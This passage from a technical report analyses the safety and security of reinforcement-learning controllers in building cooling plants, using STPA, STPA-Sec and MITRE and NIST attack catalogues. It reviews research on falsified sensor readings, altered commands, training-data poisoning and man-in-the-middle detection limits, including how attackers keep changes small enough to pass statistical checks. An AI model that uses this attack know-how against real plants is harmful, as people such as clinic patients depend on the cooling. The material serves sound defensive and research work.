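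The analyst then works out loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft that brakes automatically on landing. While its anti-skid system is operating, the wheel-speed signals can drop briefly to zero although the aircraft is still moving. If the brake computer treats zero as "stopped", it will not brake. No component has failed, so a search for failed components would probably miss this scenario. Other scenarios cover safe commands that have no effect, for example because a valve sticks or another controller overrides them.

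The scenarios lead to requirements, such as a rule that the brake computer must not infer a stop from wheel speed alone. They also supply test cases.

### Adding an attacker

STPA-Sec, a 2013 extension, keeps these steps and adds deliberate causes to the loss scenarios. Wherever a scenario involves a false measurement, a flawed control rule or a command that doesn't reach its target, the analyst also considers whether someone could have caused it deliberately. This small change intentionally comes late in the method, when the team already knows which commands could cause harm, so the team doesn't have to start by guessing who might attack.

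Khan and Madnick think this leaves security as an afterthought. They rephrase each hazard as an attacker's aim and give every controller security duties as well as safety duties. In their analysis, a chiller's controller must keep the water at its setpoint, refuse connections from devices it cannot identify, and record every change to its settings. Some of the causes they identify have little to do with the machinery. In one case study, they found that night-shift operators had installed films, music and games from suspicious sites on the control system to relieve boredom.

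Khan and Madnick list one unsafe control action for the chilled-water setpoint, in which the supervisory system sends the chillers an incorrect value. This is incomplete because the handbook requires context, and whether 47°F is incorrect depends on what the building needs. The table below applies all four types of error to BCOOLER's setpoint command in the building with the clinic. Every entry leads to the same hazard, supply water too warm to cool the clinic.

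| Type of error | Command and context | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No colder setpoint arrives when the clinic needs more cooling | The link to the AI provider fails, and the building is slow to return to its old rules | Someone with access to the link blocks the setpoints |
| Wrong | A setpoint of 47°F arrives when the supply water must not exceed 45°F | The master sensor has drifted and reads 2°F low | Someone with access to the plant room cools the sensor's housing |
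| Mistimed | A colder setpoint arrives only after the clinic has become too warm | The networks predict fifteen minutes ahead, and the building takes longer than that to cool | Someone on the control network delays the readings |
| Wrong duration | A warmer setpoint replaces a colder one before the clinic has cooled | One of BCOOLER's deliberate experiments happens to fall at that moment | Someone using the operators' shared login overrides the setting |

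The drifting sensor and the cooled sensor are now in the same row. A remedy that targets the command, such as comparing the master sensor with the chillers' own sensors, would help against both.

A setpoint can also be too low. Khan and Madnick describe surging, which happens when a compressor can't raise the refrigerant's pressure as far as it needs to. The refrigerant then flows backwards through the compressor and damages the bearings. Very cold water under a light load makes surging more likely, so a setpoint near the bottom of BCOOLER's permitted range that is harmless in July might cause damage in October. A chiller's own controller ought to prevent surging, but Leveson and Thomas would still keep the entry because in the worst case that safeguard has failed too.

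BCOOLER issued 12 commands, so it alone needs at least 48 such cells, not counting those for the operator or the building management system. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, say that most software teams don't use STPA because it takes too much labour and expertise, and they propose that language models do part of the work. For an app that recommends hiking trails, a language model helped them find 145 losses and then 1,159 hazards. Finding the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. With human supervision, they merged the hazards into 50, and they designed remedies for three.

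This makes hazards easy to list but does little to help choose among them. Fifty is several times the number Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some of the fifty, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features of the app rather than dangerous states. For a plant, a language model could reasonably draft the 48 cells if someone who knows the chillers goes through them. Experts make mistakes too. One entry in Khan and Madnick's table describes the chiller failing to speed up when the water is below its setpoint, but the chiller doesn't need to speed up then.

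### One function with no parts

Assigning duties to each controller works best if the controller has separate parts. Leveson and Thomas divide their brake computer into one part that decides on automatic braking and another that works the hydraulics, and examine each against its own duties. An engineer could do the same with the cooling plant's old Sequence of Operations by finding the rule that keeps the water cold enough and checking it. A trained neural network has no such rule, and because the same weights contribute to every output, the engineer can't identify the ones responsible for the clinic.

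BCOOLER is easier to break down than most systems because its search procedure, fixed limits and hand-written chiller rules are separate parts. The step that discards any candidate action likely to push a measurement out of bounds seems to be responsible for keeping the water cold enough, but it uses predictions from the same ten networks that rank the candidates by energy use. If the networks misjudge how the building responds on a humid evening, the step meant to catch the error will rely on the same wrong predictions.

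The process model causes a similar difficulty. In an earlier version of their study, Khan and Madnick (2020), in *Cybersafety Analysis of Industrial Control Systems*, listed eight things that a chiller's own controller has to know, such as whether the lubricating oil is ready and whether the motor is too hot. One of the eight has three possible values and the others have two each, so the number of contexts is

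$$3 \times 2^7 = 384$$

An analyst could go through 384 contexts in a few days. BCOOLER took in 50 measurements, and even if each could only be high or low, there would be $2^{50}$ contexts, or about $10^{15}$. Leveson and Thomas describe their four types of error as a provably complete list of the ways a command can go wrong, but the list doesn't limit the number of contexts in which that can happen.

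Most measurements have little to do with any one hazard, so nobody would examine them all. An engineer can read hand-written rules to see which measurements a command depends on and ignore the rest, but an analyst working with a trained network doesn't know in advance which ones are safe to ignore.

The same problem may arise at plants whose operators don't think they have a learned controller. Khan and Madnick's site buys recommendations from an energy-management company, whose software uses predictive analytics to find the most efficient operating points. The software could also change the plant's settings remotely, although the site doesn't use this feature. In the 2020 version, the software's only safety duty is to keep its recommendations within the generator's limits. If the owner turned the feature on, the software would control the chilled water without any duty concerning the water's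 temperature.

### Treating development as a control loop

One way to address the missing parts is to extend the diagram to the people who produce the policy. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that used STPA on systems with learned components. All 31 modelled the system in operation, only two also modelled its development, and none examined the learned model's internals. Qi and colleagues propose a method, DeepSTPA, that covers both development and the model's internals.

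Qi and colleagues treat each stage of the machine-learning life cycle (data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment) as a control loop. The developers are the controllers, their decisions are the commands, and test results and operating experience are the feedback. In reinforcement learning, the first stage is preparing the environment, where developers write the reward and build the simulated situations for training. The four types of error still apply, but "wrong" is subdivided so that an analyst can also record a command as invalid, incomplete or perturbed.

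One example is a car's emergency braking system that uses reinforcement learning. In ordinary STPA, the analysis stops at a component that fails to send the correct braking signal. With the development loops included, it can continue back to a developer who wrote an incomplete reward, perhaps by leaving out a secondary goal, or who chose poor training settings.

DeepSTPA also divides the neural network into its layers and looks for errors in each. One error is a layer that scans the input in steps so large that it loses detail. Another is a gap between the network's highest estimated value for any action and the true highest value. The remedies include more varied training data, a better balance between trying new actions and repeating good ones, and a reward that gives more frequent guidance.

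The analysis of layers seems less useful than the analysis of development. Its remedies are not specific to the car and could be found in most textbooks on reinforcement learning. Its entries also lack a context, which Leveson and Thomas consider essential. For example, scanning in large steps is a fixed property of the design, so an engineer cannot tell from it on which road, or in what light, the car will fail to brake.

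Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA and STPA on six attributes. They judged that DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA "partially", but that DeepSTPA takes more time and is harder to use. Qi and colleagues developed DeepSTPA themselves, and a larger diagram will produce more entries whether or not those entries are good. The ratings do not show that any of the additional causes has made a trained system fail.

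For the cooling plant, though, the development loop is worth including because BCOOLER's training job replaced the policy every day. The analysis can therefore treat the policy as a controlled process. The command is "deploy tonight's model", and the feedback is the model's score on a few dozen known relationships. The command can be missing, so that a summer model is still running in autumn. It can be wrong, if a bad model gets an acceptable average score. It can come too early, before anyone has repaired the day's faulty readings. A poor model can also stay in service too long, because nobody checks the score again until the next night.

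Someone with permission to edit the historian's past records could deliberately cause the wrong deployment. The data-flow diagram also showed this threat, but an STPA diagram of only the running plant would omit it, because no current reading or command passes through those records.

### Testing the policy phase by phase

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) train a single policy on the complete task, because some of its useful behaviour comes from balancing several aims at once, and then test it separately in each phase of the mission. They define the phases mainly from the order of events in successful missions and from experts' knowledge of the task.

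For each phase, the analyst fills in the usual table of unsafe control actions. The team then looks for loss scenarios by running the trained policy many times, rather than by reasoning about a diagram. In these runs it adds disturbances such as noisy sensors, slow actuators, wind or fog, each at several strengths. The team uses the results to set limits on where the policy may operate and to improve its reward and training. It then tests the retrained policy and repeats the cycle until the results meet the safety criteria.

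Senczyszyn and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that had to deliver a package within half a metre of a target in a forest while staying at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. They trained the controller for 20 million time steps, then divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. The published results concern obstacle avoidance. In each run the drone started at a fixed distance from one or more trees and had to reach the same distance on the far side. They did 20 runs in each condition.

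| Obstacle | Wind (m/s) | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree | 0 | 20 | 100% |
| One tree | 2.25 | 20 | 100% |
| One tree | 4.5 | 19 | 95% |
| One tree | 9 | 11 | 55% |
| One tree | 18 | 8 | 40% |
| Three trees | 0 | 18 | 90% |

They attribute most of the failures to avoidance that was either too weak or too strong. They conclude that the policy is safe to deploy in conditions that closely match its original training, which they take to mean obstacles that don't vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second.

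The figures don't support that conclusion. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of at least 19 successes in 20 runs is

$$20p^{19}(1-p) + p^{20}$$

With $p = 0.75$ this comes to about 0.024. A drone that failed one run in four would do this well about once in forty such tests, which is roughly the conventional cutoff for treating a rate as compatible with the data. Even 20 successes in 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 83%. To show with 95% confidence that the drone fails less than once in a hundred runs, the team would need about 300 runs without a failure, which should not be hard in a simulator. The sharp fall at 9 metres per second is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between one tree and three could easily be.

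The other objection, which a larger sample would not remove, is that Senczyszyn and colleagues counted a run as successful if the drone got past the tree, even if it came closer than 0.25 metres. They had named coming that close as their first hazard, and it happened even with a single tree and no wind, so the policy was unsafe by their own list of hazards. The aim of STPA is to keep the system out of hazardous states, since whether one of them ends in a collision may depend on luck.

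They responded to both weaknesses by adding training stages with increasing wind, each lasting 3 million time steps, and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They left out the results for lack of space, so the experiment shows that testing can find a fault but gives no evidence on whether retraining fixes it.

The disturbances also came from a fixed list, and nobody chose them to do harm. Random sensor noise partly cancels out, but an attacker can push every reading in the same direction at the most damaging moment. A success rate is an average over the tested conditions, and an attacker needs only one condition that makes the controller fail. The experiment therefore shows how the controller handles weather and trees, but provides very little evidence about security.

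Testing the phases separately has a drawback too. If each of the three phases succeeded 95% of the time and failures were independent, the whole mission would succeed about 86% of the time. But failures are unlikely to be independent, because a drone that leaves the navigation phase too fast will reach the trees in a state that a test with a standard starting point may never include.

The equivalents of take-off and landing in a cooling plant could be phases such as the morning start, a hot afternoon near full capacity, a quiet night, winter days when the compressors are off, and the handover between BCOOLER and the old rules. The lack of a simulator is a greater obstacle. Luo and colleagues had none good enough for training, and 20 runs of a hot afternoon in a real building would take most of a summer. The method suits a plant like Fadhili better, because Fadhili had a simulator from the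 start. Even there, the results would apply only to the version of the policy that the engineers tested.

### Two diagrams of one plant

*Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) directly compares control actions with data flows. It analyses a system that unlocks a car from a smartphone, once with STPA-Sec and once with the paper's own version, which keeps the same steps but starts from data flows. The STPA-Sec analysis includes one scenario in which someone has maliciously modified the phone's software. The data-flow analysis splits this into three: the encryption step is skipped but reports success, someone has replaced the key, or someone has changed the algorithm. A single weakness in the data flow also affects several commands, because registering, logging in and locking the doors all use the same encryption and the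 same channel.

Yu and colleagues argue that STPA-Sec pays too little attention to confidentiality, because a command can have the right effect even if someone reads it in transit. STPA-Sec does tend to underemphasise confidentiality, but it doesn't exclude it. Their own STPA-Sec analysis includes a leaked password, and Leveson and Thomas let the owner list leaked information among the losses. Yu and colleagues invented one of the methods they compare and used only a toy example, but applying both methods to the cooling plant gives similar results.

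| Case at the cooling plant | Data-flow diagram with STRIDE | Control actions with STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|
| The master sensor drifts | Missed, because nobody has altered any data | Found, as a cause of a wrong setpoint |
| A colder setpoint comes too late | Found only if someone delays the data | Found whatever the cause |
| Someone edits the historian's old records | Found, as tampering with a data store | Found only if the diagram includes the daily training |
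| Someone copies the historian's records | Found, as information disclosure | Missed, unless the owner counts leaked data as a loss |
| Operators share a login | Found, as repudiation | Found only where it could lead to a harmful command |
| An unusual mix of readings leads the networks to a bad setpoint | Missed | Found as a possibility, without the readings that would cause it |

STRIDE shows who could access which parts of the system, but it left the analyst of this plant with 74 unranked threats. STPA-Sec shows why those threats would matter, so a team that uses both can trace each threat to an unsafe control action and set aside those that lead to none, apart from leaks and missing records, which need a separate decision. The team can also start with a vague scenario, such as "someone delays the readings", and use the data-flow diagram to find which network carries the readings and who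 has access to it.

Tracing threats to losses ranks the threats by severity but doesn't show how likely they are. Khan and Madnick concede that owners can't use their method to decide which scenario to deal with first.

Only the last row of the table is specific to learned controllers, and combining the two diagrams is not enough to analyse it. An analyst can write "the networks misjudge the building" in the column of accidental causes without learning which of the 50 measurements would have to change, or by how much.

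## What an attacker can reach, know and hide

Who the attacker is determines which of BCOOLER's 50 measurements would have to change, and by how much, to produce a bad setpoint. Someone who can falsify one thermometer's readings and knows nothing about the policy can do much less than an engineer at the AI provider who has a copy of the networks. Researchers who attack learned controllers therefore start with an attacker model, a statement of what the attacker can reach, what the attacker knows, and how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed.

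### Access, knowledge and stealth

An attacker can interfere with a learned controller in five places: the observations it receives, the actions it sends, the training data, the reward signal and the model file.

A false reading or an altered command misdirects the plant only while the attacker keeps interfering, but a false training record does its harm later, when the attacker may have long since left. Because BCOOLER retrains daily, a false reading would misdirect the plant immediately and then do further harm as training data.

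The reward signal is the easiest of the five to forget. If the power meter on one of BCOOLER's chillers read low, the networks would learn that this chiller used less power than it really did, and the search would favour it, even if every temperature reading in the building was correct.

Researchers usually distinguish three degrees of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge, called white-box, has the trained weights and can calculate the policy's response to any input. An attacker with partial knowledge has only a record of what the controller observed and did, and can use it to train an imitation. An attacker with no knowledge can only make changes at random. BCOOLER is retrained nightly, so a stolen copy of its weights would be out of date within a day. This probably protects it little, because each day's networks are trained on almost the same records as the previous day's and may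 respond in much the same way.

An attack is stealthy only relative to a particular check. A reading can pass a range check and still look odd to an operator, or look normal to the operator and fail a statistical test over a month of data. To stay hidden, an attacker normally has to make smaller changes, which do less damage. This limit doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to stop the plant once and doesn't mind if the attack is discovered afterwards.

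### Two kinds of bounded change

An attack on observations adds a small error to the policy's input. If $s_t$ is the true set of readings at step $t$ and $\delta_t$ the error, the controller's action becomes

$$\tilde a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta_t), \qquad |\delta_{t,i}| \le \epsilon_i \ \text{ for every measurement } i$$

The bound $\epsilon_i$ is the most by which the attacker may alter measurement $i$, and it is zero for a measurement the attacker can't reach. An attack on actions leaves the readings alone and adds the error to the policy's output:

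$$\tilde a_t = \pi(s_t) + \delta_t, \qquad \lVert \delta_t \rVert \le b$$

Here $\lVert \delta_t \rVert$ is the overall size of the change across all the commands, and $b$ is its limit. In both cases the attacker looks for the errors that minimize the total reward.

An observation attack can only produce commands the policy can give. No matter how an attacker falsified BCOOLER's readings, the chillers' setpoints would stay between 40 and 52°F. The commands would also come from the genuine program, so nothing in the command log would look forged. An action attack can go outside the policy's range, but the command that arrives then differs from the one the controller sent. At BCOOLER's sites, such a mismatch would be only weak evidence of an attack, because the building management system could also legitimately alter commands.

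### What the public catalogues list

Analysts can usually start from three public catalogues of known kinds of attack. NIST's catalogue is *AI 100-2*, and its current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). *Adversarial Machine Learning* classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For predictive AI, its index groups attacks into those that make a model unavailable, make its outputs wrong, extract private information, or arrive through a supplier. The second group includes evasion, which changes the inputs of a model in use, and several kinds of poisoning.

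MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes the other two catalogues. ATLAS covers attacks on machine-learning pipelines, language-model applications and AI agents (Thoughtworks, *MITRE ATLAS*, 2026). It grew from 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025) to 84 and 42 that November (Vectra AI, *MITRE ATLAS explained*), and Cunningham (2026) reports further techniques and case studies in May 2026. Each technique now has a maturity level. Most attacks on learned controllers fit the level "feasible", which means that the technique has worked in a research setting.

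ATT&CK, the older MITRE catalogue, records what real intruders have done to ordinary computer systems. A separate part covers industrial control systems (ICS), including false reports to operators and unauthorised commands to equipment. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes version 20, released in October 2026, which lists 78 techniques, 10 campaigns and 18 kinds of industrial asset in the ICS part. Version 20 also adds AI-related techniques, but MITRE put them in the part for business networks, so a plant engineer who consults only the ICS part will not find them.

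Combining the three catalogues still leaves gaps. The index in *AI 100-2* has no entry for a falsified reward or an altered actuator command. ATT&CK for ICS covers the altered command as an event in the plant, but not how a well-informed attacker would use the learned policy to choose it. The most serious gap is that the catalogues don't link their entries when an attack spans more than one of them. For example, a false temperature reading is an ICS technique. It later becomes poisoned training data, which belongs in ATLAS or *AI 100-2*, and then leads to warm water in a clinic, which is an industrial impact again. An analyst has to join these entries by hand, and the cooling plant's data-flow diagram is a better guide to how they connect than any of the catalogues.

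None of the three helps much with the drifting master sensor. Vassilev and colleagues explicitly exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary, and ATT&CK covers only what intruders do.

### False readings in a simulated building

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) measured how bounded false readings affect a building's energy controller in CityLearn, a simulator that uses recorded data from Californian homes. The controller charged and discharged one building's battery to reduce demand on the grid, using 31 inputs such as outdoor temperature, sunshine, electricity price and the battery's charge. Each run covered a year in hourly steps. The attacker could alter the readings and, in most of the tests, knew the controller's weights.

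Of the several controllers trained, one chose among 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging, and another could choose any level in a continuous range. Without an attack, the two performed almost equally well. The table gives the building's electricity use as a multiple of its use with no controller. The 5% bound refers to the range of each measurement.

| Attack | Controller with 20 fixed levels | Controller with a continuous range |
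|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | Almost the same |
| Push the action away from the controller's choice, 5% bound | 0.89 | 1.02 |
| Swap charging and discharging, 5% bound | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| Force the most wasteful action, no fixed bound | 3.27 | Not reported |

Changing the controller's decisions was easier than using them to do harm. In another test on the controller with fixed levels, false readings altered about 99% of its actions, but electricity use rose only from 0.88 to between 0.91 and 0.93, because most of the new actions were close to the old ones. To do serious damage, the researchers trained a second program to waste as much energy as possible and used false readings to make the controller copy it. Electricity use more than tripled, but the temperature readings were off by several degrees every hour, which any operator would notice.

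Broda-Milian and colleagues then made the false readings more plausible by limiting each change to 3% of the measurement's range, leaving the clock and the solar output alone, and ruling out impossible values such as negative sunshine. Electricity use still rose by nearly 10% for the controller with a continuous range, which cancels most of the saving that justified installing it. For the controller with fixed levels, the attacks that passed the same statistical test added only about 3%.

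The test found no significant difference between a year of false readings and the true ones. That is a strong result for the attacker, since a real defender would not have the true readings for comparison. But the same test clearly separated the two sets when it was applied to the changes from each hour to the next. An attacker who falsified readings all year would therefore leave a trace, but one who needed to falsify only a few hours during a heatwave might not, because most of the individual changes were within the normal range.

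Knowledge mattered as much as access. Random errors of up to 20% of each measurement's range did no significant harm. An attacker who trained an imitation of the controller on past observations and actions could cancel the savings of the controller with fixed levels, but only by altering readings by about 13% of their range. For one of the controllers with a continuous range, about 6% was enough. The researchers began to detect attacks statistically at 3%, so in this simulator an attacker without the weights could not do much harm without becoming detectable.

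Training a controller against a simulated attacker reduced the damage, but the hardened controller used more energy on ordinary days. Broda-Milian and colleagues do not generally recommend such training for this kind of attack. Restricting the controller to fixed levels helped more and had almost no downside.

BCOOLER also chose among fixed candidate settings, which is mildly encouraging. But it had around 100,000 candidates at each step, against 20 for the battery, so neighbouring candidates were much closer together and the protection may not carry over. The small size of a stealthy change is more worrying. On a thermometer whose readings span 12°F, a 3% change is about a third of a degree. One of BCOOLER's chillers had a sensor that disagreed with the master sensor by 2°F without any tampering, so a building's ordinary sensor errors could easily hide an attack of this size.

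### Altered commands

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) reported the main early experiment on action attacks in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their attacker knew the controller's weights, could alter every command within a limit, and could practise in a copy of the training environment. They compared two attacks with the same total amount of interference. One spread the interference evenly across time steps and chose the most damaging change at each step. The other looked five or ten steps ahead and concentrated the interference where it would do the most harm.

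The experiments used game-like simulators, including one in which the controller must land a spacecraft. With the smallest allowance, spread over five steps, only the look-ahead attack reduced the controller's score. With a larger allowance, both attacks reduced it, and beyond a certain point looking ahead added little. The look-ahead attack concentrated on the lander's vertical engine. In one run, the craft touched down, rose again and hovered until time ran out, losing points for the fuel it burned.

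A plant team that tests a controller by adding the same small error to every command may see no effect and conclude that the controller is robust, when the same total error concentrated at the right moments would break it. Timing is likely to matter in a cooling plant too, since a wrong command to switch off a chiller has consequences for hours. Lee and colleagues didn't examine whether anyone would notice the attacks, and the spacecraft in their game has no independent safety system. The results can therefore be used to compare attacks with one another, but not to estimate damage to real machinery.

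### Poisoned records in a reactor testbed

In this literature, the setup closest to a real plant is a nuclear testbed at the Georgia Institute of Technology. *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense* (Spirito and Lamb, 2023), a report for Idaho National Laboratory, describes how Lamb connected a simulated pressurised-water reactor to a real PLC, a training database and a learned control system. One model detected malfunctions from 70 plant variables, another classified a steam generator's operation as steady or changing, and a third forecast the generator's flows and levels.

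Lamb built two versions of the system, one with models tuned by hand and one with models that software selected and tuned automatically. She attacked the training data, the live data and the models themselves for each of three models in both versions, making 18 attacks in total. She assumed the attacker was an insider from an outside company who had physical access to the control system's network during a reactor outage, a connection to the training database, and a thorough understanding of the design. The attacker could use maintenance as a cover story, because retraining the models during an outage is normal.

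In the poisoning attack, the attacker set one variable in the training records, the flow of feedwater into the steam generator, to its highest recorded value throughout. After retraining, the malfunction detector and the steady-state classifier worked almost as well as before, but the forecaster became less accurate. While the reactor was changing power, the forecaster's average error rose from 0.20 to 5.02 in the hand-tuned version and from 0.014 to 7.18 in the automatically tuned version.

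The two forecasters also went wrong in opposite directions. The hand-tuned model predicted too little flow, which could lead the control system to add too much water. The automatically tuned model predicted about 210 kilograms per second too much, which could lead the system to add too little and let the steam generator run dry. Meanwhile, the malfunction detector detected nothing unusual. Spirito and Lamb expect the reactor's separate safety systems to cope, and they consider a shutdown and an investigation the most plausible outcome. For the attack on live data, they report that false data on the feedwater valve's position could shut down a normally running reactor.

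These harms to the reactor are partly inferred. The design included a fourth model to choose control actions, but the tested version omitted it, so nobody measured how the system would have acted on a poisoned forecast. The conclusion that neither version is inherently more secure rests on ratings of likelihood and impact. It compares two ways of building learned models, so it doesn't show whether a conventional controller would have done better.

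The experiment also doesn't show how many false records it takes to change a policy. The attacker overwrote the variable throughout the data, and a simple plot would have shown a flat line instead of a varying one. BCOOLER gained about 10,000 records a month, so one falsified day would be roughly 3% of the first month's data. No one has tested whether 3% would be enough to change the policy, or whether BCOOLER's few dozen known relationships would expose the false records.

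Spirito and Lamb call the poisoning a trojan, but that word usually means a model trained to behave normally until a particular pattern appears in its inputs. Their chapters on trojans in that sense describe hypothetical cases, and one refers to "the dataset you shared earlier", which looks like unedited chatbot output. Those chapters therefore deserve less weight than the measurements.

### When a controller can notice that its readings are false

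A man-in-the-middle attacker sits between the controller and the plant and sends the controller invented readings while steering the real plant somewhere else. Rani and Franceschetti (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a learned controller could detect such an attack without a model of the plant. Their attacker starts with no knowledge of the plant, watches it for a while, and then invents readings that fit what it has learned.

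The method uses the controller's learned action value function, $\hat Q(s,a)$. After every step the controller can compare the return it predicted with what followed:

$$d = \hat Q(s,a) - r - \gamma \hat V(s')$$

Here $r$ is the reward received, $s'$ is the next state, and $\hat V(s')$ is the highest return the controller expects from there. If the readings are genuine and the controller's estimates are wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the average of $d$ over many visits to the same state and action stays within $(1+\gamma)\epsilon$ of zero. The controller raises an alarm when any average goes outside that range.

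An attacker whose picture of the plant is slightly wrong will invent readings that are slightly wrong too. Let $\Phi$ be the smallest shift in expected return that those mistakes cause, over all states and actions. Rani and Franceschetti prove that the method can guarantee both detection and freedom from false alarms only if

$$\Phi > 2(1+\gamma)\epsilon$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 1$, for example, the guarantee applies only if the attacker's mistakes shift the expected return by more than 3.8. An attacker who understands the plant perfectly has $\Phi = 0$ and can't be caught this way, however long the controller waits. If the attacker interferes only a fraction $\nu$ of the time, $\nu\Phi$ replaces $\Phi$, so the mistakes of an attacker active a tenth of the time must be ten times as large for the guarantee to apply.

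They also prove that the controller's learning time must grow at least in proportion to the attacker's, whatever method it uses. This matches their simulation, which has 11 positions in a line and three possible moves. Plotting one learning time against the other gives a nearly straight boundary between detection and failure.

The proof is more useful to a threat modeller than the simulation, because it shows that detection depends on the controller having more experience of the plant than the attacker. A building's historian holds the same records that the controller learned from. Someone who copies it immediately has as much experience as the controller, and the controller may then have no advantage. Reading the historian therefore looks like preparation for an attack that the controller couldn't detect, though it appeared earlier as a minor leak about when the building is busy.

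Several assumptions are hard to meet in a plant. The states and actions must be few enough for the controller to visit each combination many times, which is impossible with 50 continuous measurements. The controller must have learned from genuine readings, so the guarantee fails if the attacker was already present during training. The plant must also stay the same after training, and Rani and Franceschetti leave changing plants to future work. Their formula for the learning time contains the factor $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 9 at the simulation's $\gamma = 0.4$ and about 3,600 at $\gamma = 0.9$, a more natural choice when actions have effects for hours.

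### Conventional controllers can be fooled too

These attacks are not limited to learned controllers. *Adversarial Examples for Model-Based Control* (Li, Topcu and Chinchali, 2022) applies them to controllers that engineers designed with explicit equations. Its main example is a linear quadratic regulator, a textbook controller for a plant with linear equations and a cost function made up of squared quantities. The regulator decided how much to charge a battery, given a forecast of electricity demand. The attacker knew the equations and could alter the forecast, but the controller always received the battery's true charge.

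If $S$ is the true demand over the whole period and $\hat S$ the forged forecast, the extra cost is

$$\Delta J = (\hat S - S)^{\top}\, \Psi\, (\hat S - S)$$

The matrix $\Psi$ depends only on the plant and how the designers defined cost. The worst damage a forgery of total size $\delta$ can do is $\delta^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Psi$ and measures how strongly the controller amplifies the most harmful pattern of error. That pattern is the same every day, so the attacker doesn't need to know the real demand or how full the battery is.

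On real demand data from the eastern United States, the largest of three forecast forgeries raised the cost by 8,500% on average, far more than random errors of the same size. The smallest, a tenth of the size, raised it by 85%, as the square in the formula predicts. This cost is a mathematical penalty for letting the battery stray from half full and for charging it hard, so it can't be converted into a bill or compared with the 10% in CityLearn. The simulated battery has only one variable, but the result still shows that a controller can be vulnerable to small, well-chosen errors even when a person wrote its equations.

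Stuxnet is an earlier, similar example from a real plant. Security researchers discovered this malware in 2010, after it had reached the controllers of uranium centrifuges in Iran. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while playing back recordings of normal operation, so the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The plant's control system had no learned components. The attackers could reach both the actions and the observations, knew the equipment in great detail, and put a lot of effort into staying hidden.

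Rani and Franceschetti regard replayed recordings as the easier kind of deception to catch. The defender can add a small secret signal to the commands and check that the readings respond to it, because recorded readings won't. BCOOLER's deliberate experiments incidentally provided a similar signal, since a recording made last week would not show the plant reacting to today's experiments. They would help detect a replay only if someone checked the readings against them.

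A fair test of whether learning adds to the danger would put a learned and a conventional controller on the same plant and optimise an attack of the same size against each. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. They simulated a plant with one input and one output and subjected its sensor signal to a growing bias, extra noise, and freezing at the last value. The learned policies adjusted the settings of a conventional controller instead of issuing commands directly. The conventional controller was either a PID controller, which reacts to the present, accumulated and changing error, or a model predictive controller, which plans ahead using a model of the plant.

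These combinations had the lowest average error and the least variation of all the controllers compared, including conventional ones. A reward for steadily reducing both the current and the accumulated error gave the most resilient behaviour, while a reward for quick improvement gave faster training but weaker recovery.

The comparison suggests that learning can help when signals are bad. However, the disturbances were not chosen to exploit a particular controller's weaknesses, so they are more like faults than like the attacks in CityLearn. One measure of resilience is also odd, because it gives a score of zero to a controller that exactly recovers its earlier performance. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the error after the attack to the error before it.

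On this evidence, sensitivity to false inputs comes from feedback and forecasting, which learned and conventional controllers share. Broda-Milian and colleagues found that the choice between fixed levels and a continuous range made more difference than the learning algorithm, and engineers face that choice with any controller. Learning adds two problems. The first is that an attacker can reach the controller through its training data, a route that doesn't exist for a controller with fixed equations. The second is that engineers generally have to search for inputs that damage a large neural network's performance, whereas for a linear controller they can calculate $\delta^2\lambda_1$ before installation and decide whether it is acceptable. A search that finds nothing worse than a 10% loss does not establish that nothing worse exists.

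### The record of real incidents

The attacks that researchers in this field cite as precedents were all on conventional systems. Rani and Franceschetti list Stuxnet and attacks on Ukraine's power grid, a German steel mill, an Australian sewage system and the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Spirito and Lamb mention spyware at nuclear plants in Gundremmingen, Germany, and Kudankulam, India, but it did not directly compromise the core control systems at either plant. The October 2026 release of ATT&CK adds campaigns against US water utilities, and MITRE's summary of the release mentions no learned controller among the targets. Every attack on a learned controller described above took place in a simulator or a testbed.

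So the public evidence for such attacks is experimental, but that doesn't mean none has happened. Few plants had learned controllers with write access until recently, and many operators don't know whether they have one. An attack that kept each false reading within a third of a degree would also look like a worn sensor, and the maintenance crew who replaced it would have no reason to report an intrusion.

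## Why the controller's inputs are hard to specify in advance

The controller will respond to a false reading with a setpoint, whether the reading comes from a worn sensor or an intruder, and nobody may have tested that response. Testing every possible set of readings is infeasible. Even if each of 50 readings could only be high or low, there would be about $10^{15}$ combinations. At BCOOLER's rate of 10,000 training examples a month, recording them all would take roughly nine billion years, even if none repeated.

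Engineers therefore work with an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which they have shown that a controller works. BCOOLER's envelope comes from three months of trials at each of two sites. Luo and colleagues ran the trials while the seasons were changing, and the variety of weather made them more confident that BCOOLER would work all year. They may be right, but one of the trials ran from mid-July to the start of November, so January nights are outside the envelope until someone tests BCOOLER in those conditions.

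### Four sets of inputs

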